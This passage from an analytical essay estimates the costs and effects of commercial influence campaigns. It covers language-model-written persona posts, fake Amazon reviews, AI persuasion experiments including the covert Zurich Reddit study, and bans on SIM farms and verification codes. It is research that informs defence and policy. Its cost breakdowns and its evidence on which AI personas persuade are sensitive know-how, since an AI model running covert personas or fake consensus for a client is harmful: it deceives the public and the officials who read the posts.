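The left side is the cost of checking and generating one draft, divided by the usable share because the agency also pays for the drafts it rejects. Since *m* is small, the condition is approximately *u* > 1/*s*. Someone who can check six drafts in the time it takes to write one post saves money once slightly more than one draft in six is usable.

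Nobody knew the true values, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges, with *s* between 2 and 10. On average, the model became worthwhile when 25 percent of its drafts were usable (95 percent interval: 12 to 51 percent). If 75 percent were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million (interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing.

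Ten million posts is a plausible number for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that operations linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each produced about 17 million. Few commercial clients need that many. If each of the delivery company's two hundred residents posts twice a day for three weeks, the campaign needs 8,400 posts. Local writers paid $20 an hour and producing 15 posts an hour would take 560 hours and cost $11,200. If they instead checked drafts, at six times that speed, and could use three-quarters of them, they would take about 124 hours and cost about $2,500.

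Including $3,000 for everything else, the campaign costs $14,200 by hand and about $5,500 with a model. The company should pay at most $11,000, so using a model turns a bad purchase into a reasonable one, provided that *p* really is 2 percent.

### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that is often a single word. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post and a top price of $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's rate for GPT-4 at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and the small GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents. Prices for small models have fallen especially fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July the company cut the price of Luna's predecessor by about 80 percent, to $1.20, three weeks after launch.

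A persona needs more than 40 tokens, though, because the model has to read Marion's file and the conversation before it answers a neighbour, and it may also reason before it writes. The table assumes that each draft takes 3,000 tokens of reading and 500 of reasoning and writing. It keeps Musser's other ranges and a usable share of 75 percent, and changes only the model's price.

| Model | Model's charge per draft | Usable share needed to break even | Cost of ten million posts | Saving compared with $4.4 million by hand |
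|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musser's 2023 range, on average | 1.2 cents | 25% | $1.3 million | $3.1 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | 0.055 cents | 20% | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 4.4 cents | 36% | $1.8 million | $2.6 million |

The cheaper model, Luna, costs less than a twentieth of the 2023 average, but using it increases the saving by only about $100,000 because almost all the remaining cost is the wages of the people who check the posts. Using Astra for every post would cost more than Musser's arrangement did, because Astra processes much more text and generates much more reasoning, though the discount for text it has already processed could cut its charge by up to half.

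The agency would save much more by checking fewer posts. Musser thought that most campaigns would still need a person to approve each post, unless the aim was only distraction. By 2025, the commercial service that Anthropic described was letting Claude decide whether its personas should like, share or answer a post. If a person checked only one of Luna's drafts in ten, ten million posts would cost about $94,000. But if 5 percent of the drafts were bad, about 450,000 bad posts would go out unchecked. Musser noted that Twitter accounts had already posted ChatGPT's standard refusals. Mistakes like that raise *q*, the chance of exposure, which offsets some of the saving in wages.

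Some of the other assumptions have held up better than others. The wage range still looks reasonable, since 2,000 ringgit a month comes to between $2 and $3 an hour for full-time work. The figures for checking speed came from studies of programmers and were always a rough guide to how fast people can check propaganda. Musser also assumed an established operation that had already paid for its accounts, which he thought might cost more than the writing. A small firm starting from nothing has to pay for both the accounts and the writing.

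He also left out quality, such as the clumsy phrasing of people writing in a foreign language. Ong and Cabañes' beach photograph captioned "I'm so relax" would be cheap to correct today. An agency that once needed a native speaker for each language can now use one model for all of them, so translation has probably become even cheaper than the table suggests. The saving is smallest where labour was already cheap. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)* reports that a pro-Russian network in Moldova paid its members 600 to 3,000 lei a month, or roughly $35 to $180. Real people still did the posting in that network, which DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) traces to the autumn of 2024.

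Musser also asked whether AI companies could remove the saving by catching operators and closing their accounts. If an operator's only alternative were writing by hand, a company would have to detect about 4 percent of outputs before its model was no longer worth using. If the operator could switch to a slightly worse model that anyone can download, detection could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or 7 cents per post.

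That alternative has become more practical since 2023. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing needed for several harmful campaigns, including a network of disinformation bots, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Ten older graphics chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough even for the high estimates. The simulation assumed that small models write well enough, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. An operator can also buy from another company. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists 66 cents per million output tokens for its cheaper text model outside peak hours, close to Luna's price. Yet several of the operators that OpenAI and Anthropic caught had used those companies' models. Musser had expected some propagandists to prefer a convenient tool to the cheapest one.

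### Readers and credibility

Accounts became cheap before language models arrived, mainly because of bulk verification and the reuse of each SIM card. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that fake accounts cost more in 2025 than in 2024 on every platform they compared, and concluded that manipulators now have to spend more for the same effect. Even so, a fake account costs far less than an agency once spent finding a willing citizen by telephone.

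Cheap text does not by itself bring readers. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of up to 100,000 AI agents, in which a post can affect a simulated citizen only after the network has shown it to that citizen. This rule is a design choice and proves nothing about real voters, but it describes the agency's problem well. The agency can use a model to write ten thousand comments for a few dollars, but most of them may never be seen.

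*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that winning one vote through chatbot conversations costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for human persuasion. This saving of 26 to 52 percent is smaller than the saving from using a language model for writing, because the campaign still has to pay to reach each voter. Of 8,253 people who saw an ad for the chatbot on Meta's platforms, only 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. The recruits may have been easier to persuade than the average American, so the true cost per vote could be higher.

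Showing people a message is much cheaper than talking with them. The Riga centre's advertisements cost about 63 euro cents per thousand views, and a thousand fake views on X cost about 6 cents. The delivery company could afford even the advertisements, but it hired Marion so that its message would not look like advertising. According to PPC Land, a Facebook account that can run advertisements also costs more, at €1.44, about 17 times the price of an ordinary one.

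The alternative is to pay someone who already has an audience. In GMA News' *PHL online troll earns between P30,000-P70,000 a month, leader bares*, a Philippine operator called Don said that a well-known influencer could charge 30,000 pesos for one post, as much as an entry-level troll earned in a month. The figure is old, but influencers have no reason to charge less because of language models, since clients pay to reach the influencers' followers.

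A model can't much shorten the time a persona needs to become credible. Marion still needs four months to build up a four-month posting history. Cheap production may even reduce *p* if officials trust letters less once they are easy to fake, so a lower *C* doesn't guarantee a better return.

### Small buyers and long shots

Ignoring exposure, a campaign pays when *p* is greater than *C*/*V*, so lower costs make campaigns worthwhile at longer odds or for smaller stakes. If an outcome is worth $10 million, a campaign costing $500,000 needs at least a 5 percent chance of changing it, while one costing $10,000 needs only a 0.1 percent chance. A buyer who expects *p* to be 1 percent needs $50 million at stake to justify the first campaign, but only $1 million to justify the second.

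Fixed costs matter most to small buyers, such as a delivery company that wants to influence a single council vote and can't spread the costs over other campaigns. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, suggests that lower costs make these tools available to small political groups and commercial interests. It gives local council elections, where turnout is around 15 percent, as a possible target. In a ward of 4,000 voters, that turnout would mean 600 votes, and a few dozen could decide the seat.

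Small buyers already existed before language models. In its 2019 test, the NATO StratCom COE in Riga found that junior and local politicians in Europe and the United States were among the buyers or beneficiaries of fake engagement. The newer product is a group of two hundred fake residents who keep up a conversation for weeks, which used to require a staff of writers.

Low costs also favour buyers who can repeat the same attempt. Suppose a delivery chain faces similar bans in 100 towns, each worth $600,000 to it, and spends $5,500 on each campaign. With *p* at 2 percent, it should expect two campaigns to change decisions and 98 to fail. The two changed decisions would be worth $1.2 million, and all 100 campaigns would cost $550,000. An investigator who examined ten of the 100 would probably find only failures and might conclude that the chain had wasted its money. Failed campaigns are therefore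 weak evidence that buying them is irrational, but they don't show that it is profitable.

When a story costs almost nothing to produce, it can be worth publishing even if very few people click. Publishers of false news for advertising money already work this way. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 Facebook pages that posted invented stories to readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The operators wanted advertising revenue and had no client whose opinion they needed to spread.

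A buyer of influence has more trouble measuring results than a publisher, who can count clicks. The chain's calculation depends on *p* being 2 percent. If *p* were 0.2 percent, the chain would lose most of its money. To reliably detect a rise from 30 to 32 percent, it would need to compare about 8,400 votes with campaigns and as many without. Low prices may help ineffective sellers survive, because few clients would pay to seriously investigate what they got for $5,500.

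The client also pays the agency's price, which may be far above its costs. The cheapest reported subscription to Doublespeed is $1,500 a month, or $9,000 over six months, about 34 times the lower estimate for 1,000 verified Facebook accounts. The comparison is rough because the fee covers phones, software and staff as well as profit. But if sellers keep most of what they save on writing, *C* will fall less for buyers than for sellers. No published record of campaign prices shows how much of the savings sellers have passed on.

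As the other costs fall, the cost of exposure makes up more of the total. In the delivery company's case, *qL* was $1,000, compared with $5,500 for the campaign. If the company supplied supermarkets that would drop it over a scandal, raising *L* to $500,000, *qL* would be $10,000 and the campaign would not be worth buying, even with a language model. A company created last month, with no customers or reputation, would have almost nothing to lose from exposure.

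## Do these operations change minds, sales or decisions?

The delivery company's calculation depended on *p*, the chance that its campaign would change the council's decision. The example used an invented value of 2 percent, and no published study appears to have measured *p* for a real commercial campaign. Researchers have instead measured four narrower outcomes: how many real people see the material (reach), where a platform places it (ranking), whether it changes readers' opinions (persuasion), and whether they buy anything (sales). Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a thousand residents could read Marion's post about the pharmacy's morning delivery without changing their minds, and a resident who was persuaded might never tell a councillor.

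The evidence is strongest for sales, because Amazon shows how well each product is selling. It is weakest for official decisions, because the regulators' votes on net neutrality and gas heaters each had several plausible causes besides the fake comments.

### More posts, few readers

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations that used AI. They found that the campaigns had become faster and larger but that their material was still poor, although researchers had predicted in early 2023 that language models would also make such campaigns more convincing. The material included ungrammatical posts, profile pictures with an AI tool's watermark and video presenters whose lips didn't match their words. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, sometimes left its instructions to the model in the published article. Judging by public likes, comments and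 shares, real audiences mostly ignored the material. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy work for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks and sells protection against such campaigns. Graphika would gain from a more frightening result, which makes this one easier to believe.

Most of the nine operations were linked to states, but one probably involved a commercial seller. After OpenAI exposed an operation called Sneer Review in June 2025, Graphika saw accounts on X using the same methods to praise China, attack China, support Russia and promote India's ruling party. The campaigns repeated every week. The most likely explanation for the contradictory positions is that a firm was working for several clients. The accounts got almost no attention apart from what they faked themselves.

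Public counts of views, subscribers and likes can overstate or understate an operation's reach. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. At the 2022 price of €10 for 90,000 views, an engagement panel would have supplied that many views for about €13,000. That doesn't prove that anyone bought them, since people often watch a video without commenting. CopyCop's posts drew little engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign interference judged that the operation had become highly visible, and people can see a story elsewhere without liking the original post.

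The laboratories' ratings of commercial campaigns are consistent with Graphika's review. Of High Five, LKM, the Malaysian platform, the Kenyan marketer and Trolling Stone, only Trolling Stone was rated above Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

Some AI personas do attract an audience. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels on which invented experts, or fake versions of real ones, talk about world affairs, gold, silver and investment. Viewers subscribe and sometimes ask the experts questions, even though most of the YouTube videos carry a label saying that AI made or altered them. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts belonged together, but they think advertising money may be the motive for some. These channels cover subjects that many people already look for, whereas a hired campaign has to promote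 whatever its client wants, even if few people are interested in it, such as the case for night deliveries.

### Moving up a list

A campaign can also try to reach people by manipulating the software that selects what they see. In Kenya, eight of eleven paid hashtags reached Twitter's trending list. Fake engagement alone may achieve much less in an ordinary feed. The NATO centre in Riga bought nearly 100,000 interactions for its 2025 test posts, and almost no real users saw them. But the posts were deliberately bland and came from new accounts, so livelier posts might have done better.

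Feeds are hard to study because each user sees a different one and platforms don't publish where a post appeared. Amazon's search results are easier to study, since anyone can search for a keyword and record a product's position. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, did this for about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying fake reviews.

The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A member would find the product on Amazon by searching for keywords, buy it, wait about ten days, give it five stars and receive a refund through PayPal. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. Because the reviewers had bought the products, Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases.

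After a seller began recruiting, its product moved closer to the top of the search results, with its position number falling by about a third. The product barely slipped for at least two months after the recruiting stopped, even though Amazon was deleting many of the reviews. The purchases themselves may have helped, because Amazon's software registered each one as a customer searching for a keyword and choosing that product.

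### What fake reviews did to sales

These reviews cost far more than a comment from a panel. Suppose a seller charges $25 for a phone charger that costs $15 to make. For each fake review, the seller gives away a charger and pays about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission, for a total of about $19. Each additional sale to a real customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after two or three sales. If the charger cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight. Ignoring the risk of punishment, fake reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers of cheaply made products with large markups.

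In the weeks after a seller began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from around 16 to around 20 units a week. The ratings gain disappeared within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer but fell once the seller stopped recruiting, so the fake reviews did not start a lasting cycle of real sales and praise.

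Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertisements at the same time, which could explain part of the increase. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had begun trying to buy reviews just before or during the purge and ended up with almost no increase in reviews. The researchers compared these products with similar ones among the 1,307 whose sellers had started at other times.

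Amazon ranks products by sales, with the best seller in first place. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22 percent, while the others' fell by about 16 percent. A product ranked 20,000th would thus have slipped to about 24,400th without its fake reviews, but climbed to about 16,800th with them. The second number is 31 percent lower than the first, but the paper gives the reduction as 45.5 percent, apparently because it measures the difference against the smaller number.

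The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 74 unlucky products, and a reduction of anywhere between 14 and 45 percent would fit the data. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand jumped for some goods and collapsed for others. The comparison allows for changes that affected every product in a given week, but not for those that affected only certain kinds of product. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had come four weeks earlier or later, the difference vanished, which makes a coincidence less likely. I find the result convincing evidence that fake reviews increased sales, but a less convincing measure of how much. The version He and colleagues published in 2022 still reports a large causal effect.

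Customers bore some of the harm. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. Products that had been on sale for less than sixty days when recruiting began did worst, and two months after it ended, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one-star. The angry reviews tended to mention breakage and wasted money. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the products' reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, while the average recruiting campaign lasted 23 days.

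Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) used the same kind of data to model the whole market in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. They estimated that consumers lost about 24 cents, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. In the model, the typical product with fake reviews could sell for 23 cents more, while the typical product without them had to sell for 6 cents less to compete.

An experiment found a much larger loss. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether British consumers saw fake reviews before choosing among products. The loss was 12 cents for every dollar spent, according to Gandhi and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the experiment mostly measured harm to people who saw fake reviews, because the market model also covers shoppers who bought honest products and benefited from lower prices.

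It is less clear whether fake reviews hurt Amazon. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li estimated in their 2024 draft that removing all fake reviews would slightly reduce Amazon's revenue, but in their 2025 revision they conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

### Reviews written by a model

A language model would save the phone charger's seller almost nothing, because nearly all of the $19 pays for the charger and the fees. A model is more useful on sites where reviewers don't have to buy anything. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could reliably tell AI-written fake product reviews from real ones.

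Readers seem to value reviews less when they suspect AI. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, collected Yelp reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants and Amazon reviews of cameras and related products, then ran them through a commercial AI detector. Flagged reviews got fewer votes for being useful or helpful, but the differences were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation on Yelp and a seventh on Amazon. The detector makes mistakes, and people who use AI may write worse reviews for other reasons.

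In one experiment, researchers told some participants the truth about who had written a review and misled others. Participants rated reviews described as AI-written less useful and less persuasive, regardless of who had written them. When they believed a person was the author, they rated the AI's reviews no lower than the human ones. AI-written reviews are therefore good enough for an agency to use as long as readers don't suspect that a model wrote them.

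Fake reviews may now influence some shoppers who never read them. Many Amazon product pages show an AI-written summary of customer reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* reports that products with more fake reviews got summaries that were more positive than the products' average ratings justified. It also gives some evidence that this bias improved those products' sales ranks.

### Changing a stranger's mind

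Marion has to change an opinion, and no equivalent of a sales rank shows whether that worked. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask people for their views before and after reading something, or compare readers with non-readers.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024) took articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran and Russia and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points. They then surveyed more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 percent of those who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with about 47 percent of those who had read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version. Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, so the study did not measure whether the effect lasted.

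AI models can change people's political views more through conversation than through a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models and rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A 200-word message from a model moved average agreement by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

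The researchers also found that telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which weakens the case for paying extra to tailor messages to each voter, as the Malaysian platform promised to do for 222 constituencies. However, models told to supply facts were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

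A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who received paid time to prepare and cash prizes for success. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models were more persuasive by a clear margin. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with help from the AI that had beaten them, and separately limited the models to short messages written at human speed.

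| Persuader | Average words per message | Average wait for a reply | Change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under a second | About 13 points |

A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it had no limits, compared with 12 when it was held to a debater's length and speed. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Because the experiment limited length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims separately, it can't show which of the three affected persuasion.

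The third row of the table matters most for a covert campaign. If Marion answered a neighbour in under a second with 294 words of freight statistics, nobody would believe she was a retired nurse. A believable persona has to give up most of what made the AI better than the debaters. Even so, if people would talk to it for that long, a model that argues as well as a coached champion would be very good value for an agency that used to hire junior staff.

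The effect also carried over to behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. However, giving away part of a bonus from researchers is easier than giving away one's own money or changing one's vote.

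Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. This might not matter to the delivery company, which needs the council's support for only a few weeks. A political client who starts a year before an election would probably have to keep repeating the message.

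### From a paid conversation to a Facebook group

The participants in these experiments were paid and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In the 2026 study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through Facebook may look at Marion's comment for two seconds or never see it.

In the advertising test in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had a proper conversation with the chatbot. If each of those 73 changed by 12.9 points, as in the experiment, the average change among everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.11 points on a scale of 100. After ten months, it would be less than 0.02 points. Volunteers may be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants, but the average change would be small under any plausible assumption, because more than 99 percent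 of the audience never had a proper conversation with the chatbot.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck. In the newer study, the researchers add that in mass persuasion campaigns, the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. An agency would therefore gain more from doubling Marion's readership than from making her arguments 10 percent more persuasive.

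The experiments could also underestimate the effect of a covert campaign. In each conversation the participant faced a single stranger, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of an apparent crowd. Marion has four months of posts about her garden and 199 apparent neighbours who agree with her.

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to these conditions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some replies, a model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. Members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers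 reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. Some members had discussed painful subjects with an invented persona. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

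The figures are also weak evidence of what a hired campaign could do. The researchers did not randomly assign human commenters to a comparison group, so the human rate included jokes and hurried one-line replies. People came to the forum willing to change their minds, unlike residents arguing about lorries. They award deltas publicly, out of courtesy as well as to report a changed opinion, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Invented experience may also have made the comments more persuasive, because readers are likely to defer on trauma to someone who claims to be a trauma counsellor. The test does show that AI personas could hold conversations for months on a busy forum, with an audience looking for good arguments, without anyone exposing them.

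### Fake consensus or limited demand?

Schroeder and colleagues worry more about many personas working together than about one persuasive persona. They expect groups of AI agents to join communities, copy their members' habits and fake a consensus. People who look to their peers when forming opinions would then adjust their views to a majority that doesn't exist. The researchers present this as an emerging danger whose eventual impact is still unknown.

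Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effect on results that many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Sceptics argue that false stories were already plentiful before language models, and that their effect is limited by how many people want them and have time for them, which extra supply does not change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* supports the point about supply. It examined 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

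The two sides are partly talking about different things. A false article reaches only people who choose to open it, so demand limits its audience. A fake consensus doesn't depend on that demand, because residents who open the local paper's post out of concern about lorries also see the forty comments underneath, thirty of them from the agency. The sceptics' argument about demand therefore applies strongly to LKM's fake newspapers but only weakly to Marion's replies.

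They also differ on how much we can learn from 2024. Few known campaigns that year used a model to decide whom to answer, and most of the 2024 evidence concerns images, videos and articles. But in the 2025 and 2026 cases, models wrote thousands of replies and hardly anyone responded. This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues. They could reply that investigators mostly catch the clumsy campaigns, which is probably true but isn't evidence that the skilful ones work.

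Both sides argue in general terms and understate how much the size of the discussion matters. High Five's several hundred comments under one news story could hardly look like a majority among about 23,000. In a town's Facebook group, where ten real people might comment on a planning proposal, twenty fake neighbours would outnumber them two to one. I think the sceptics are more convincing on national elections so far, but their evidence has little bearing on small groups, where a commercial client with a local problem would go.

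Data from the platforms could settle much of this. Facebook has records of how many real members saw each fake reply, how long they stayed and what they wrote afterwards. Suppose it found one network in 400 local groups and, because of the workload, removed the accounts from a random half of the groups three weeks before the rest. Researchers could then compare what real members wrote and how they answered a survey in the two sets of groups. If many people had seen the personas but opinions were the same in both sets, the warning about fake consensus would look much weaker. If real members moved towards the false majority, limited demand could not be the whole explanation. Knowingly leaving fake accounts online would be hard to defend, but removals often take weeks anyway, and an accidental delay could serve the same purpose as Amazon's purge.

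### Real people who look fake

Even a campaign that persuades nobody can make other people less believable. In Knight and colleagues' experiment, readers found a real person's review less credible when they were told that AI had written it. This effect largely disappeared when they learned that the review came from a verified experience, so they seem to have worried more about invented customers than about the use of AI. A real retired nurse who opposed the lorry ban would face the same suspicion, with no verification badge to counter it.

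Suspicion also tends to fall on the wrong people. Gandhi and colleagues found that shoppers estimated reasonably well how common fake reviews were, but were poor at identifying which products used them. In their model of Amazon, this mistrust did limited damage because sellers who could no longer rely on good ratings had to lower their prices. When a council wrongly ignores emails from real residents, no similar benefit makes up for the harm.

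Dismissing real political opponents as bots could be a common mistake, though neither study shows how often it happens. Suppose 1,000 accounts comment on a proposal and 50 of them are fake. A fairly perceptive reader spots 70 percent of the fake accounts and wrongly suspects 20 percent of the real ones. That reader would suspect 35 fake accounts and 190 real ones, so 84 percent of the suspected accounts would belong to real people.

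Fake letters can help a client even if they convince no one, because they can lead officials to disregard real letters too. Suppose 300 real residents write in favour of the lorry ban and 40 write against it. The agency's 200 letters then arrive, and a councillor realises that many of the letters in her inbox are fake. If she ignores them all, the ban's supporters lose their majority of 260, which benefits the delivery company.

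## What makes the trade more expensive?

The campaign was worth $12,000 to the delivery company. Running it with a language model cost $5,500, and the risk of exposure cost another $1,000, which left a gain of $5,500. A new law or a better detection system would have to add more than that gain to the cost before the campaign became a bad purchase. It could do so by raising the price of accounts, readers or writing, or by making exposure more likely or more damaging. Most of the measures in force in late 2026 probably add much less, and some of them also burden people who have never bought fake engagement.

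### Fewer phone numbers

Britain has banned SIM farms, the machines that receive verification codes in bulk. The Crime and Policing Act defines a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards to make calls or send or receive messages. Owning or supplying one without a good reason is now an offence. Tracking freight counts as a good reason, so a delivery company could lawfully own one. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the ban took effect six months later. The government proposed a penalty of an unlimited fine in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

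It is too early to say whether the ban has raised prices. The University of Cambridge's average of 10 cents for a British code predates the ban, so it can serve as a baseline. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) reports eight arrests after a mobile operator found a way to spot suspected SIM farms on its network. But that investigation concerned payment fraud. Police recovered more than a million stolen card details, and the report doesn't mention influence work.

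One obvious gap in the law is that it covers removable SIM cards but not eSIMs, which are built into a phone. Comms Council UK's *Peers press Government on fraud reimbursement and platform responsbility* (2026) reports that Lord Vaux tried to add eSIMs, warning that the ban could otherwise be obsolete from the start. The government replied that physical SIM farms were the most immediate and proven risk, and that ministers could widen the definition later without a new Act.

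The other gap is geographical. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reports doubts about the ban's effect, because many scam calls are thought to come from abroad. British SIM cards can also receive texts abroad. The Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes suspects who allegedly travelled around Europe buying SIM cards in bulk for machines in Lithuania. The police think the cards were probably used to commit fraud and open fake accounts on Facebook, Telegram and other services. If a vendor can buy cards in London and use them in machines abroad, a British ban on the machines may not reduce the supply of British numbers by much.

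### What happened when Russia banned the sale of codes

Russia's 2025 rules forbid handing over the information needed to register or log in to an online account, including a code sent by text, according to Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down*. An ordinary offender faces a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles, roughly $400 to $600. Organisers who act for gain face up to three years in prison.

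Vendors reacted quickly and had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers by September 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. This is the clearest evidence that a law can remove a country's numbers from the open market, but also good evidence that removing Russian numbers matters little to buyers who don't need them.

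The earlier estimate was that running 1,000 Facebook accounts for six months takes 2,950 verified accounts, which would require about 3,280 codes if 90 percent of the codes work. The table shows what those codes would cost at average prices between July 2024 and July 2025 if every account had to come from one country.

| Country | Average price of a code | Codes for 1,000 accounts over six months |
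|---|---|---|
| Russia, before the ban | $0.08 | $260 |
| Britain, before its ban | $0.10 | $330 |
| United States | $0.26 | $850 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $10,600 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $16,200 |

A buyer who lost access to Russian codes and switched to British ones would pay about $70 more over six months. If every country's codes cost as much as Japan's, the buyer would spend more on codes than on wages for the four operators who run the accounts. But no country can raise the buyer's costs that much alone, except on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where an operation needs local numbers.

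Euronews (2025) reports that the Cambridge researchers favour regulating SIM cards and enforcing identity checks to raise these prices. But SIM cards are also expensive in Japan and Australia, so the high prices there don't show how much identity checks would achieve alone. Russia has long required buyers of SIM cards to show identification, yet its codes were among the cheapest. An identity requirement will not do much if sellers can get round it with borrowed or forged documents. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (2025) reports that the man in the first criminal case under Russia's new law on transferring phone numbers was accused of using fake powers of attorney.

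Police can also go after a vendor that sells numbers from many countries. In October 2025, European police arrested seven people in a raid on a network that rented out phone numbers. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) says the group had defrauded more than 3,000 victims of several million euros. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* reports that police seized 1,200 machines and 40,000 active SIM cards, and that fraudsters had used the service to open almost 50 million accounts. At 10 cents per verification, those accounts would have brought in about $5 million.

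The raid closed two websites, but the Cambridge researchers had identified seventeen vendors. The surviving vendors could have raised their prices or taken over the customers without raising them. The index that Dek and colleagues built could be used to compare prices before and after the raid, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

### The cost to people who need anonymity

A ban on SIM farms barely affects ordinary users, since hardly anyone needs a machine with five SIM cards. Identity rules, however, affect everyone who buys a phone number, including a woman hiding from a violent husband, an employee who wants to report a crime at work, and a migrant without the right papers. They also create a record of who owns each number, which a government can later use for other purposes.

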